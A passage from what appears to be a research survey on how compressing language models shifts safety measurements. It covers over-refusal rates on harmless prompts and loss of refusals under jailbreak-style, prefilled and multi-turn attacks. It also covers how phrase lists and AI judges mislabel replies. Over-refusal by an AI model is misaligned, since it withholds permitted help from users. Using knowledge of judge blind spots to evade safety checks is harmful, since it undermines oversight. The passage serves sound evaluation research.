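### Small models that moved in opposite directions

Averaging over several models can hide changes in over-refusal that each model's own rate would reveal. Abbas and colleagues ran the 250 harmless XSTest prompts through eight models with fewer than two billion weights. The pooled refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% after 4-bit loading with NF4, but four of the models had changed significantly. The table shows the changes for those four in percentage points. The harmful prompts are from AdvBench.

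| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −15.2 |

With 4-bit loading, the smallest Qwen refused 56 more harmless questions out of 250. But the four changes in over-refusal add up to only 5.2 points, an average of 0.65 points across the eight models, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that 4-bit loading has no effect on over-refusal.

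Testing only harmful prompts would also have missed most of this. Of the four models, only SmolLM2-360M changed significantly in how often it refused harmful prompts, and it refused fewer prompts of both kinds. Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to have improved, since it refused far fewer harmless prompts and almost as many harmful ones as before. But its baseline refused 99.8% of the AdvBench prompts, most of them probably by wide margins, so a model's tendency to refuse could weaken considerably before its AdvBench refusal rate fell.

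None of the four models clearly got worse in both directions. Llama-3.2-1B refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones, but its 0.4-point drop on harmful prompts amounts to two prompts out of 520. Abbas and colleagues labelled replies to harmful prompts with a corrected phrase detector and replies to harmless prompts with WildGuard, and they could compare WildGuard's XSTest labels with a human's on only eight replies.

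### Whether one error predicts the other

A model that refuses more of everything should give fewer harmful answers and more over-refusals. If all models lay on this one trade-off, an evaluator could infer one error rate from the other and skip the harmless prompts.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 uncompressed open models using OR-Bench and found a correlation of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and complying harmfully with 0.2% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused even fewer harmless prompts, 0.3%, but complied harmfully with 29.7% of toxic ones.

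Much of the near-zero correlation comes from one unusual model, the Indian model Airavata-7B. It refused 40.7% of harmless prompts, almost four times as many as any other model, yet still complied with 11.7% of toxic ones. Recalculating from the published rates without Airavata gives a correlation of about −0.40, which suggests some trade-off among the remaining 20 models. Measured harmful compliance also depends on which model judges the responses. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but only weakly on harmful compliance (0.36).

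Other benchmarks find a strong trade-off. *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced the test, reported a rank correlation of 0.89 between the share of safe prompts and the share of toxic prompts that models rejected. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of models and partly from what each benchmark counted, since a model can avoid harmful compliance without refusing, for example by giving a harmless answer to a toxic prompt.

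Even the stronger correlations don't justify skipping harmless prompts when testing a build. They compare finished models whose developers chose how cautious to make them, and such choices mainly move the criterion for refusing. Developers don't choose where rounding errors fall, so the effects of those errors need not follow the same pattern. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA broke the trade-off within a single model by refusing more harmless prompts and fewer unsafe ones.

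### Changes that cancel between groups of people

A model's errors can also shift from one group of people to another. In the largest study of this, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized versions of each of ten chat models and compared about five million answers on 13 tests of social bias. They found the bias flips mentioned earlier, with up to 21% of responses changing while the overall score stayed steady.

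The scoring formula itself leaves room for this. One of the tests, BBQ, describes a situation involving two people and asks a question that the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Its score simplifies to

bias = (stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) / all answers

Suppose that out of 100 answers, a baseline gives 60 that are correct, 25 that are stereotyped and 15 that go against the stereotype. Its score is 0.10. A build that gives 40 correct answers, 35 stereotyped and 25 against the stereotype also scores 0.10, although it makes unsupported guesses about people in 20 more cases.

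Averages over groups and models can also hide large changes in opposite directions. Across all 50 quantized models, biased BBQ answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. For the five versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The extremes for individual builds were −14.1% for short people, in a GPTQ build of that model, and +18.6% for men, in a plainly rounded 4-bit build of Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Hua and colleagues say this range occurs within the same model, but their detailed results show the two extremes in different models. The best-supported gap within one model is therefore about 17 points rather than 33. The extremes also come from many combinations of group and build, so chance probably inflates them.

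The 21% figure is less reliable than the BBQ results because it depends on a judge model's labels of open-ended conversations. When a person checked that judge on three similar tests, only 64% of the changes it had flagged were real. On BBQ, where the program reads the model's choice directly from its probabilities, 13–14% of responses flipped.

Answers flipped more often when the margin between options was narrow. When a model was very unsure, its answer changed 10–20% of the time on most tests, compared with under 2% when it was confident. Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its answers then flipped. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that uncertainty causes flips, though the fine-tuning may have changed other things too.

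Hua and colleagues measured biased answers and did not break refusals down by group, but changes in refusal rates can cancel out across groups in the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a set of statements about different groups of people, but 16.3% of the prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A compressed model could refuse harmless questions about one group much more often and questions about the others slightly less often, and still have the same overall over-refusal rate as the baseline.

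## How the choice of test prompts changes the verdict

A set of harmful prompts can reveal lost refusals only if it includes requests that the original model came close to answering. Rounding errors rarely overturn refusals of blunt requests, which the original model refuses by a wide margin, but they overturn refusals of borderline requests more easily. The choice of prompts can therefore decide whether a compressed model looks safe.

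### Prompts near the boundary

*QuantiBias* gives a formula for how often compression changes a model's behaviour. It applies the formula to stereotypes, but the same reasoning works for refusals. Let m be the margin by which the baseline favours refusing, ρ(m) the distribution of margins across the test prompts, and σ the size of the noise that compression adds. Then

share of prompts the build answers = ∫ ρ(m) · Φ(−m/σ) dm

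The compression method determines σ, and the evaluator sets ρ by choosing the prompts. In an invented example, the baseline refuses every prompt in two sets of 100 harmful prompts.

| Margin | Chance of flipping | Prompts in blunt set | Prompts in borderline set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 30.9% | 0 | 40 |
| 1σ | 15.9% | 5 | 30 |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 15 | 20 |
| 3σ | 0.1% | 80 | 10 |
| **Expected refusals lost** | | **about 1** | **about 18** |

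The baseline's refusal rate is 100% on both sets, so it gives no hint that one set is far more sensitive than the other.

Real builds may lose more refusals than this. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared random noise with real 4-bit rounding errors by measuring margins on the first token of each reply. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model broke, as the formula implies, but more decisions flipped than random noise would predict.

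The distribution of margins can differ greatly between test sets. For the small decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, the margin was below one on 4% of questions like those it was trained on and 59% of questions from public benchmarks. *Sirius-Tiamat* attributes much of the difference in flips between the two groups to their margins.

Borderline prompts are good for detecting whether a build has changed, but they don't show how often its users will get harmful answers. Losing 18 refusals out of 100 borderline requests may matter little if hardly anyone sends such requests, or a great deal if people who want to misuse the model look for them. A prompt set can also be too hard to reveal a change, because a baseline that already answers nearly everything has few refusals left to lose.

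### Easier and harder sets of harmful requests

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* cites an audit of 66 quantized variants, which found that no method was consistently safest. The audit used two sets of prompts. XSafety has 200 prompts for each of 14 kinds of risk, in ten languages. OpenSafetyMini has 1,067 harder questions that people checked by hand. The audit's main comparison covered the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under four methods: AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM.

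4-bit AWQ lowered Llama's share of safe replies by 0.57 percentage points on XSafety but by 3.56 points on OpenSafetyMini. QUIK preserved safety better than AWQ in Llama but worse in Mistral, so a developer who tested only Llama would have picked the wrong method for Mistral.

The audit also included an abliterated Llama, a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. A good safety test should give such a model a much worse score, so it is a useful check on the prompts themselves. Both sets did, but the drop was much larger on OpenSafetyMini. Human labels for 4,268 replies to the harder set largely agreed with the judge model's labels, so the larger drop is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

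*Jagged Robustness* reports a similar contrast in Qwen3-4B. The requests in DeceptionBench invite the model to deceive someone, and some are deliberately morally grey. After plain 4-bit rounding, the model complied with 53.7% of them, up from 42.7%. On SORRY-Bench, whose requests break the rules more plainly, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. *Jagged Robustness* concludes that subtler safety behaviour is more sensitive to quantization.

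Some of this gap would appear even if both behaviours were equally sensitive to compression. A model that goes along with 43% of requests probably has more close decisions than one that goes along with 15%. If compression had shifted both sets of scores equally far along a bell curve, an 11-point rise on DeceptionBench would correspond to one of about 7 points on SORRY-Bench. With only 300 prompts in each test, chance could explain the difference between 7 points and the measured 4.3.

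### Prompts written like jailbreaks

Jailbreak-style prompts can reveal weaknesses that direct requests miss, but even two tests of this kind can disagree about the same build.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* tested three small chat models in two ways. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The other gave the model jailbreak-style prompts and let it begin its own reply. The table shows how each 4-bit build differed from its baseline, in percentage points. The last two columns cover refusals of harmless requests, first plain ones from XSTest and then ones written to resemble jailbreaks.

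| Model | Complied after a supplied opening | Complied with jailbreak-style prompts | Refused plain harmless requests | Refused jailbreak-style harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Only two changes in the first two columns were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe by the first test (+6.2), and Llama looked safer by the second (−10.3). Neither model showed a clear change on the other test. Llama refused the plain harmless requests in XSTest about as often as before, which would have supported the view that it had improved with no drawback. Only the harmless requests in jailbreak style suggested that it had become more likely to refuse prompts because of their style.

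The two tests used different requests as well as different openings. Repeating the first test's approach on the second test's prompts, with a generic compliant opening, produced no significant change in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama. The result for Llama therefore seems to depend on the model writing its own opening. The result for Qwen may depend on the particular opening, the particular requests or both.

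### Multiple-choice questions about safety

SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that Wee and colleagues used, has 11,435 questions in seven categories, including illegal activities, bias and unfairness. It measures how accurately a model answers questions about safety, but a model can select the safe answer and still comply with a harmful request.

The Llama model with its refusals removed averaged 73.9 on SafetyBench, exactly the same as the original, but its share of safe free-form replies fell from 93% to 63%. The matching averages also hid changes between categories. The altered model did noticeably better on questions about illegal activities, so it must have done worse in other categories. Oddly, HotpotQA, an ordinary factual test, showed a larger difference between the two models than the SafetyBench average did. Its questions require combining facts from several sources, and accuracy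 fell from 68.4% to 58.7%.

SafetyBench can also overstate a loss of safety. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested five quantization methods on three chat models. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 76.5% to 34.7%. But the share of harmful replies rose only from 6.1% to 6.7% on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 English instructions that models should refuse, and from 9.7% to 11.0% on HEx-PHI, another English set of harmful prompts. The quantized model had become much worse at answering multiple-choice questions but only slightly more willing to give harmful answers to these prompts.

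*Jagged Robustness* found no special weakness in safety on multiple-choice tests. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B lost 5.4 points on ethics questions and 3.0 on BBQ, a social bias test, but it also lost 5.0 on science questions and 4.4 on MMLU. The changes were uneven only when the model had to write replies.

Free-form tests also have a weakness, because a broken model may be unable to write a proper refusal. When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was compressed to 4 bits, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the judge counted as fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But the share of highly repetitive replies also rose, from 3% to 42%, so it's hard to say how many of the additional failures contained usable harmful content.

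### Open-ended questions

A model may refuse harmful requests and choose unbiased options but still bring up stereotypes when it writes freely. *QuantiBias* tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B from 16 down to 1.13 bits per weight. At every precision, the model refused about 98% of openly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions. Its over-refusal rate stayed near 33%, so a release check based on these three tests would not have flagged the compressed versions.

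The same model also answered 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages, where its answers could introduce a stereotype or avoid one. Claude Sonnet 5, as an independent judge, found a stereotype in about a quarter of the compressed models' answers. The refusal and multiple-choice tests did not detect this.

It is less certain that compression made the answers more biased. The independent judge marked stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the build labelled 4-bit, 26.7% from the 2-bit build and 26.6% from the 1-bit build. Labels from a smaller judge in the same family as the tested model showed a steadier rise, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%. The independent judge's figures start at 4 bits, so they can't be compared with the original model. *QuantiBias* treats the rise on these prompts as provisional.

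A second set of open-ended prompts provides stronger evidence of a rise in biased text. On CEB, which shares no items with the first set, the independent judge flagged biased text in 13.5% of the 4-bit build's continuations and 23.0% of the 2-bit build's. The smaller judge's figures rose from 3.5% to 21.9%. Both judges' figures rose again at 1 bit, but that build came from a separately made low-bit model, so the comparison is less direct.

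Test settings also affect the verdict. By the smaller judge's labels, letting Qwen reason before answering roughly halved the share of stereotyped answers, but reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B. An evaluator who tested Qwen with reasoning on would therefore underestimate the bias users see with reasoning off.

### Other languages

Most prompt sets in compression studies are in English. Al Hakim and colleagues also used the English, Korean and Arabic prompts from MultiJail, which contains the same harmful requests in several languages. They generated three replies to each prompt and had a judge model label each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the share of safe replies before and after 4-bit compression.

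| Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | 92.9% → 93.7% | 50.9% → 45.3% | 57.1% → 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 83.3% → 80.6% | 15.2% → 9.6% | 31.9% → 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AWQ | 87.1% → 87.7% | 81.3% → 80.2% | 81.4% → 77.6% |

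English gave the most favourable result in all six builds. Qwen with GPTQ lost 0.1 points on the English test, 6.8 on the Korean and 9.1 on the Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested 8-bit methods. Leaving out one build that produced only nonsense, the average change across all 14 builds was −0.4 points in English, −3.1 in Korean and −3.6 in Arabic.

Developers probably do less safety training in languages other than English, which would leave narrower margins in those languages and explain this pattern. Gemma and Llama also gave far fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic than in English before compression. But Qwen's rates before compression were much closer together, so the baseline rate does not reliably predict how much a compressed model will lose in a language.

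These figures may overstate the loss of refusals. A reply counts as safe only if it is also valid, so a build that writes more nonsense in Korean scores lower even if it gives no more harmful answers. Another result suggests that the score measures more than preserved refusals. When Al Hakim and colleagues kept the 60% of weights they considered most important for fairness and safety at 16 bits, Llama's safe replies in Korean rose to 66.1%, more than four times the original model's rate. Protecting weights from rounding should bring a build closer to the original model, so some other change in the replies probably contributed.

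### Long conversations and agents

Nearly all the prompts described so far are single messages, but users can keep pressing after a refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe-response rates fell as users persisted, even in models that did well on the first turn. It did not test compression, but a small change in safety would probably matter more in a long conversation because each turn is another chance for a harmful answer. If a baseline responds safely 98% of the time on each turn, a compressed build does so 96% of the time, and turns are independent, the baseline has a 67% chance of getting through 20 turns without a harmful answer and the build has a 44% chance. Real turns aren't independent, since a model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again, or may become more likely to comply as the user persists.

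There is very little direct evidence on compressed models. Xu and colleagues tested two models with 4-bit key-value caches on 12 conversations in which a user built up trust, changed the subject or set up a role-play. Qwen-2.5-7B lost six of its eight original refusals, and Mistral-7B lost none of its six. These numbers don't support Xu and colleagues' claim that such conversations amplify the failures found with single prompts. On AdvBench's single prompts, Qwen had lost 90% of its refusals and Mistral had lost 15%. A model with a 15% chance of losing each refusal would still keep all six more than a third of the time.

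Agents can fail in ways unrelated to refusal. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) gave models a written procedure of ten steps plus one conditional step, along with a second procedure as a distraction. They asked for the exact steps of the first procedure and counted every step that did not belong. Their main compression method was low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones.

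A low-rank build of Mistral-7B had a perplexity 1.07 times the baseline's, but it added an average of 1.7 wrong steps to each answer. A pruned build, at 1.18 times the baseline's perplexity, added none on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank compression also produced wrong steps, but only after perplexity had risen by 29%, so a perplexity check would have caught the problem. Kennedy and Kennedy say the Qwen3-8B build passed the check too, though its ratio of 1.17 is above their limit of 1.15. The low-rank Mistral build is therefore the only one that clearly passed the perplexity check and failed the procedure test.

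Listing steps is also easier to test than carrying them out, and the model may have copied some of the wrong steps from the distracting procedure rather than inventing them. Even so, the result resembles the customer-service experiment with Gemma-4-31B, where the 4-bit build kept its success rate but called many more tools that did not exist. Neither experiment included harmful tasks, so neither tested whether a compressed agent becomes more willing to carry one out.

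### What each kind of prompt can reveal

No single set of prompts covers all of these failures, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fill the gaps.

| Prompts | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful requests | A severe loss of refusals | Early losses among weakly held refusals |
| Borderline harmful requests | Small shifts in what the model refuses | How often ordinary users will get harmful answers |
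| Harmless requests that look risky | New over-refusals of that style of request | Whether harmful requests get through |
| Jailbreak-style requests | Weaknesses to the tactics included | Resistance to other tactics |
| Multiple-choice safety questions | Whether the model recognises a safe answer | Whether it acts on that knowledge |
| Open-ended questions | Bias that the model volunteers | Whether it refuses misuse |
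| Harmful requests in other languages | Losses that an English test misses | Behaviour in untested languages |
| Long conversations | Refusals that give way under pressure | Which turn or tactic caused the failure, unless the test varies them separately |
| Agent tasks | Wrong steps and faulty tool calls | Willingness to do harm, unless some tasks are harmful |

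## How refusal detectors and AI judges distort the comparison

Even with well-chosen prompts, a safety comparison depends on labels assigned by a refusal detector or AI judge. If the detector or judge makes the same mistakes on the baseline and the compressed model, the errors mostly cancel. But compression can change how a model words its replies, which may make the labels less accurate for one model than for the other. The resulting difference in label counts looks the same as a change in safety.

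### How labelling errors enter the comparison

Abbas and colleagues put this into a formula. Let π be the share of prompts a model really refuses. The detector's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its *specificity*, c, is the share of all other replies that it correctly leaves unlabelled. The measured refusal rate is then

m = s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π)

It adds the refusals the detector catches to the other replies it mistakes for refusals. Now write f for the full-precision baseline and q for the quantized build, and subtract one measured rate from the other. Replacing s_q with s_f + (s_q − s_f), doing the same for c_q, and collecting terms gives

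m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)·π_q − (c_q − c_f)·(1 − π_q)

The part before the first plus sign is the true change multiplied by a scaling factor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the factor is 0.9, and a true loss of 10 points shows up as 9. If sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 90%, the same loss shows up as 5. Error rates that stay the same after compression can shrink a change, but they can't create or reverse one as long as the detector beats guessing.

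The rest of the formula is zero unless the detector's error rates differ between the two models. For example, a compressed model might refuse exactly as often as its baseline but word its refusals differently, so the detector misses more of them.

| | Baseline | Build |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 75% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Refusals caught, as a share of all prompts | 85.5% | 67.5% |
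| Other replies mistaken for refusals | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **Measured refusal rate** | **86%** | **68%** |

The measured rate falls by 18 points although the model has lost no refusals. The error can also hide a real loss. If true refusal fell from 90% to 80% while sensitivity rose from 80% to 90%, the measured rate would rise from 72.5% to 73%.

The standard epidemiological correction for imperfect tests subtracts the expected false alarms and divides by s + c − 1. Here it makes the comparison worse if the evaluator checked the detector only on the baseline. Applying the baseline's error rates to both models in the table changes 86% and 68% to 90% and 70%, so the false drop grows from 18 points to 20. The evaluator also has to check the detector on the build's replies.

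### A phrase list checked against people

To see how large such errors are, Abbas and colleagues checked the labels on 12,480 replies that their eight small models gave to AdvBench requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Two people labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench requests, without knowing which model or precision had produced each one.

On those 90, the original phrase list found only 33% of the refusals. It missed some because one family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which didn't match the straight one in the list. It missed others because they came after a preamble longer than the 200 characters the detector read. The 33% is misleadingly low, because Abbas and colleagues already knew about both failures and deliberately put 20 examples of them in the sample. Outside those examples, the list found 60% of refusals. Their corrected detector treats both apostrophes alike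 and reads the whole reply. Across all the AdvBench replies, the original list flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected detector did.

They also tested two classifiers, WildGuard and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which Meta built to detect unsafe text. The classifier rows below leave out four of the 90 replies.

| Labeller | Looks for | Share of real cases found | Share of its labels that were right |
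|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrase list | Refusal | 33% | 68% |
| Corrected phrase list | Refusal | 80% | 80% |
| WildGuard | Refusal | 95% | 83% |
| WildGuard | Harm | 82% | 79% |
| Llama Guard | Harm | 56% | 50% |

These rates don't carry over to ordinary replies, because the sample included extra cases where the automatic labels conflicted. Abbas and colleagues therefore sorted all 12,480 replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected phrase list detected a refusal and whether Llama Guard detected harm. They used the human labels to calculate the shares of real refusals and of harmful answers in each group, then weighted those shares by the group's size at each precision to estimate the rates for all replies. The table shows how these estimates changed from 16 bits to 4, in percentage points.

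| Measured by | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected phrase list | −4.7 | – |
| WildGuard | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| Llama Guard | – | +3.5 |
| Estimate based on human labels | −3.6 | +2.6 |

All four show that 4-bit loading weakened refusal somewhat, but counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would put the increase in harmful answers at nearly twice the human-based estimate. Of the 4.7-point drop in detected refusals, about 2.6 points became harmful answers, 1.0 became replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 were replies that people would still have called refusals. Constant error rates in the detector could only have made the measured drop smaller than the real one, so if the human-based estimate is right, those rates must have changed at 4 bits.

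That estimate depends on the strong assumption that the share of harmful answers within each group was the same at every precision. A share 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16 would eliminate the estimated rise in harm, and one 2.6 points higher would double it. In the labelled replies, the difference was 4.9 points, with an uncertainty range from −23 to +31, which is too wide to show whether the assumption holds. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, but its direction is well supported because such different methods agree on it.

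The people disagreed with each other as well. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators' agreement was only 0.38 across four categories, and 0.43 when they only had to separate refusals from other replies. They settled their differences before Abbas and colleagues used the labels. The extra hard cases probably lowered their agreement, but modest human agreement isn't unusual. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, divided replies at two cut-offs. At one, kappa was 0.61 between the judge and a person and 0.56 between two people. At the other, it was 0.57 between the judge and a person and 0.69 between two people.

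### Refusals without the usual phrases

Compressing the key-value cache can produce a result very close to the worked example. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful prompts, each after about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler. They then deleted all of the cache except the first four tokens and the last 30%. They labelled the same replies with a phrase list and with HarmBench's classifier, which checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request.

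| Model and setting | Refusals, phrase list | Refusals, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.0% → 80.5% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit weights | 99.0% → 87.5% | 99.5% → 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SnapKV | 98.0% → 98.0% | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 96.0% → 39.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench prompts | 91.0% → 86.5% | 97.0% → 92.5% |

In the first row, the model appears to have lost more than a sixth of its refusals by the phrase list's count, but none by the classifier's. A person read 56 replies on which the two disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53. Nearly all of these were *soft refusals*, in which the model declined to help without using a standard phrase. Accuracy on 100 maths and logic questions stayed at 50%, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

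The false alarm disappeared without the filler, and also with SnapKV, a method that uses the model's attention to choose which tokens to keep. It persisted when Chen and colleagues removed the safety instructions from the start of the prompt, which rules out the possibility that the model had merely lost those instructions. On the official HarmBench prompts, both labellers recorded a fall of 4.5 points, so some of that loss was probably real. The classifier is also an imperfect reference, because it counts every reply that doesn't carry out the request as a refusal, including irrelevant ones. The human check covered only replies on which the two labellers disagreed, so it could not have caught errors they shared.

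The earlier results for the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B allow a rough version of the same comparison for quantized weights. Its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points when measured with the phrase detector and by 44 when measured with the judge. If the judge's labels were correct, the detector caught 94% of the baseline's refusals but at most 46% of the build's. Assuming no false alarms, the formula gives about 41 of the 68 points as the result of the model refusing less often, and the other 27 as the result of the detector missing a larger share of the remaining refusals.

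This also complicates Kadadekar's finding that measured losses rose with the share of refusals that had a unique opening (correlation 0.78). Phrase lists tend to miss varied wording, so some correlation would appear even if those builds refused as often as before.

Phrase lists can still detect a large change. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) used one on small pruned models and checked it against a person's labels on 240 replies from unpruned, pruned and retrained versions. The list matched the person's labels on 92% of the replies and found 88% of the refusals. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. The detector could have produced such large falls by itself only if its sensitivity had dropped by roughly half, which is unlikely given that it found 88% of refusals overall.

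### Cut-off replies and broken text

Evaluators usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens to save time. The cutoff matters little for counting refusals, which tend to come early. Abbas and colleagues stopped at 64 tokens, then regenerated the replies of two models with a limit of 256. At most three refusal labels changed for each model at each precision. But a reply can open cautiously and turn harmful later, and they didn't check whether harm labels changed.

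*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* limited replies to 128 tokens. In the test that supplied the start of a compliant reply, 85% of the replies from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many began with something like a refusal and broke off around the point where they started to comply. The judge's labels differed from the human labels on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. The judge usually counted a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas the person also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. This difference helps explain why the judge found much less harm overall.

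A length limit distorts the comparison if one model takes longer than the other to get to the point. This is plausible after compression because Kadadekar found that builds with larger measured losses also wrote longer refusals. But the limit doesn't seem to have caused the rise in judged harm in Qwen2.5-3B. Judged harm rose by 6.1 points among pairs in which both replies finished within the limit, compared with 6.2 points among all pairs. There were only 33 such finished pairs, which is too few to rule out the limit as a cause.

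Broken text is a bigger problem at heavy compression. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) measured it on grade-school maths problems. It counted a reply as broken if a standard file-compression program shrank it to less than 30% of its original size, or if one three-word sequence made up more than half of it. Both are signs that the model is stuck repeating itself. Removing half the weights raised the share of broken replies from 0.3% to 27%.

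A labeller with only two categories has to put empty or incoherent replies into one of them. The phrase detector that Abbas and colleagues used counted an empty reply as a refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) altered a Llama model's internal signals until it only repeated "I", and warned that phrase matching may count this as a refusal. Llama Guard can make the opposite error. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that it labelled many incoherent one-character replies as unsafe, so measured harm rose along with perplexity.

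If a compressed model garbles 20 out of 100 replies, one labeller could therefore count them all as refusals and another could count them all as harmful, adding 20 points to the refusal rate or the harm rate. A separate category for garbled replies, such as the "invalid" label that Al Hakim and colleagues used, avoids this. The repetition test also takes little enough compute to run on every reply.

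### Harm classifiers cannot see over-refusal

Even an accurate harmful-content classifier is the wrong tool for measuring over-refusal. When a model refuses to explain how to stop a computer program, the classifier correctly labels the refusal safe because it contains nothing harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues showed this by testing versions of Gemma-2-9B that they had trained to refuse on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. For one version, phrase matching counted 36.0% of the replies as refusals, while Llama Guard's labels implied a refusal rate of 0.0%. For another, the figures were 31.6% and 0.8%. Phrase matching makes errors too, but they can hardly explain a difference between 90 refusals and none. These models were not compressed, but the failure comes from what the classifier measures, so it would affect a compressed model in the same way.

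A harm classifier judges whether a reply is harmful, so on harmful prompts it tolerates new wording better than a phrase list does. But a rising share of safe replies could come from more refusals, more harmless answers or more nonsense. WildGuard avoids part of this ambiguity by labeling refusal and harmfulness separately.

### How far judges disagree

Labels from people, phrase lists and classifiers differ less on whether a reply is a refusal than on whether it is harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, whose rates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, the judges' over-refusal rates were 8.61% and 8.71%, but their harmful compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. Their labels differed mostly on replies that gave indirect help or surrounded an answer with warnings.

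The weak correlation probably makes the judges look less consistent than they are. Many of the models had harmful compliance rates close to zero, which left few real differences for the judges to agree on. One of the authors checked 50 disputed replies and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those counts add up to more than 50 even though the judges' labels conflicted, so the check presumably counted refusals and safe answers as the same thing.

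Two judges can also give different harm rates for the same model and still measure a similar change after compression. If one judge is stricter, but equally strict with both models, most of the difference cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the baseline's rate from the build's. That seems to have happened with the eight small models, where Llama Guard and WildGuard recorded rises in harm of 3.5 and 3.9 points. Differences in strictness matter more when an evaluator uses different judges for the two models, or compares a build with a baseline figure from somebody else's test.

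### When judges do no better than a coin flip

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) give the harshest assessment of AI judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four uncompressed models with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods that included repeated sampling, altered spelling and adversarial suffixes. People then labelled 6,642 replies. The researchers tested four judges on a set drawn from these replies, half harmful and half harmless.

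HarmBench's classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and up to 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, while guessing would have been right half the time. Another judge, JailJudge, scores how harmful each reply is. For one type of attack on Llama, a harmful reply had a 48% chance of outscoring a harmless one, and for the type JailJudge handled best, a 64% chance, so moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful couldn't have fixed its errors.

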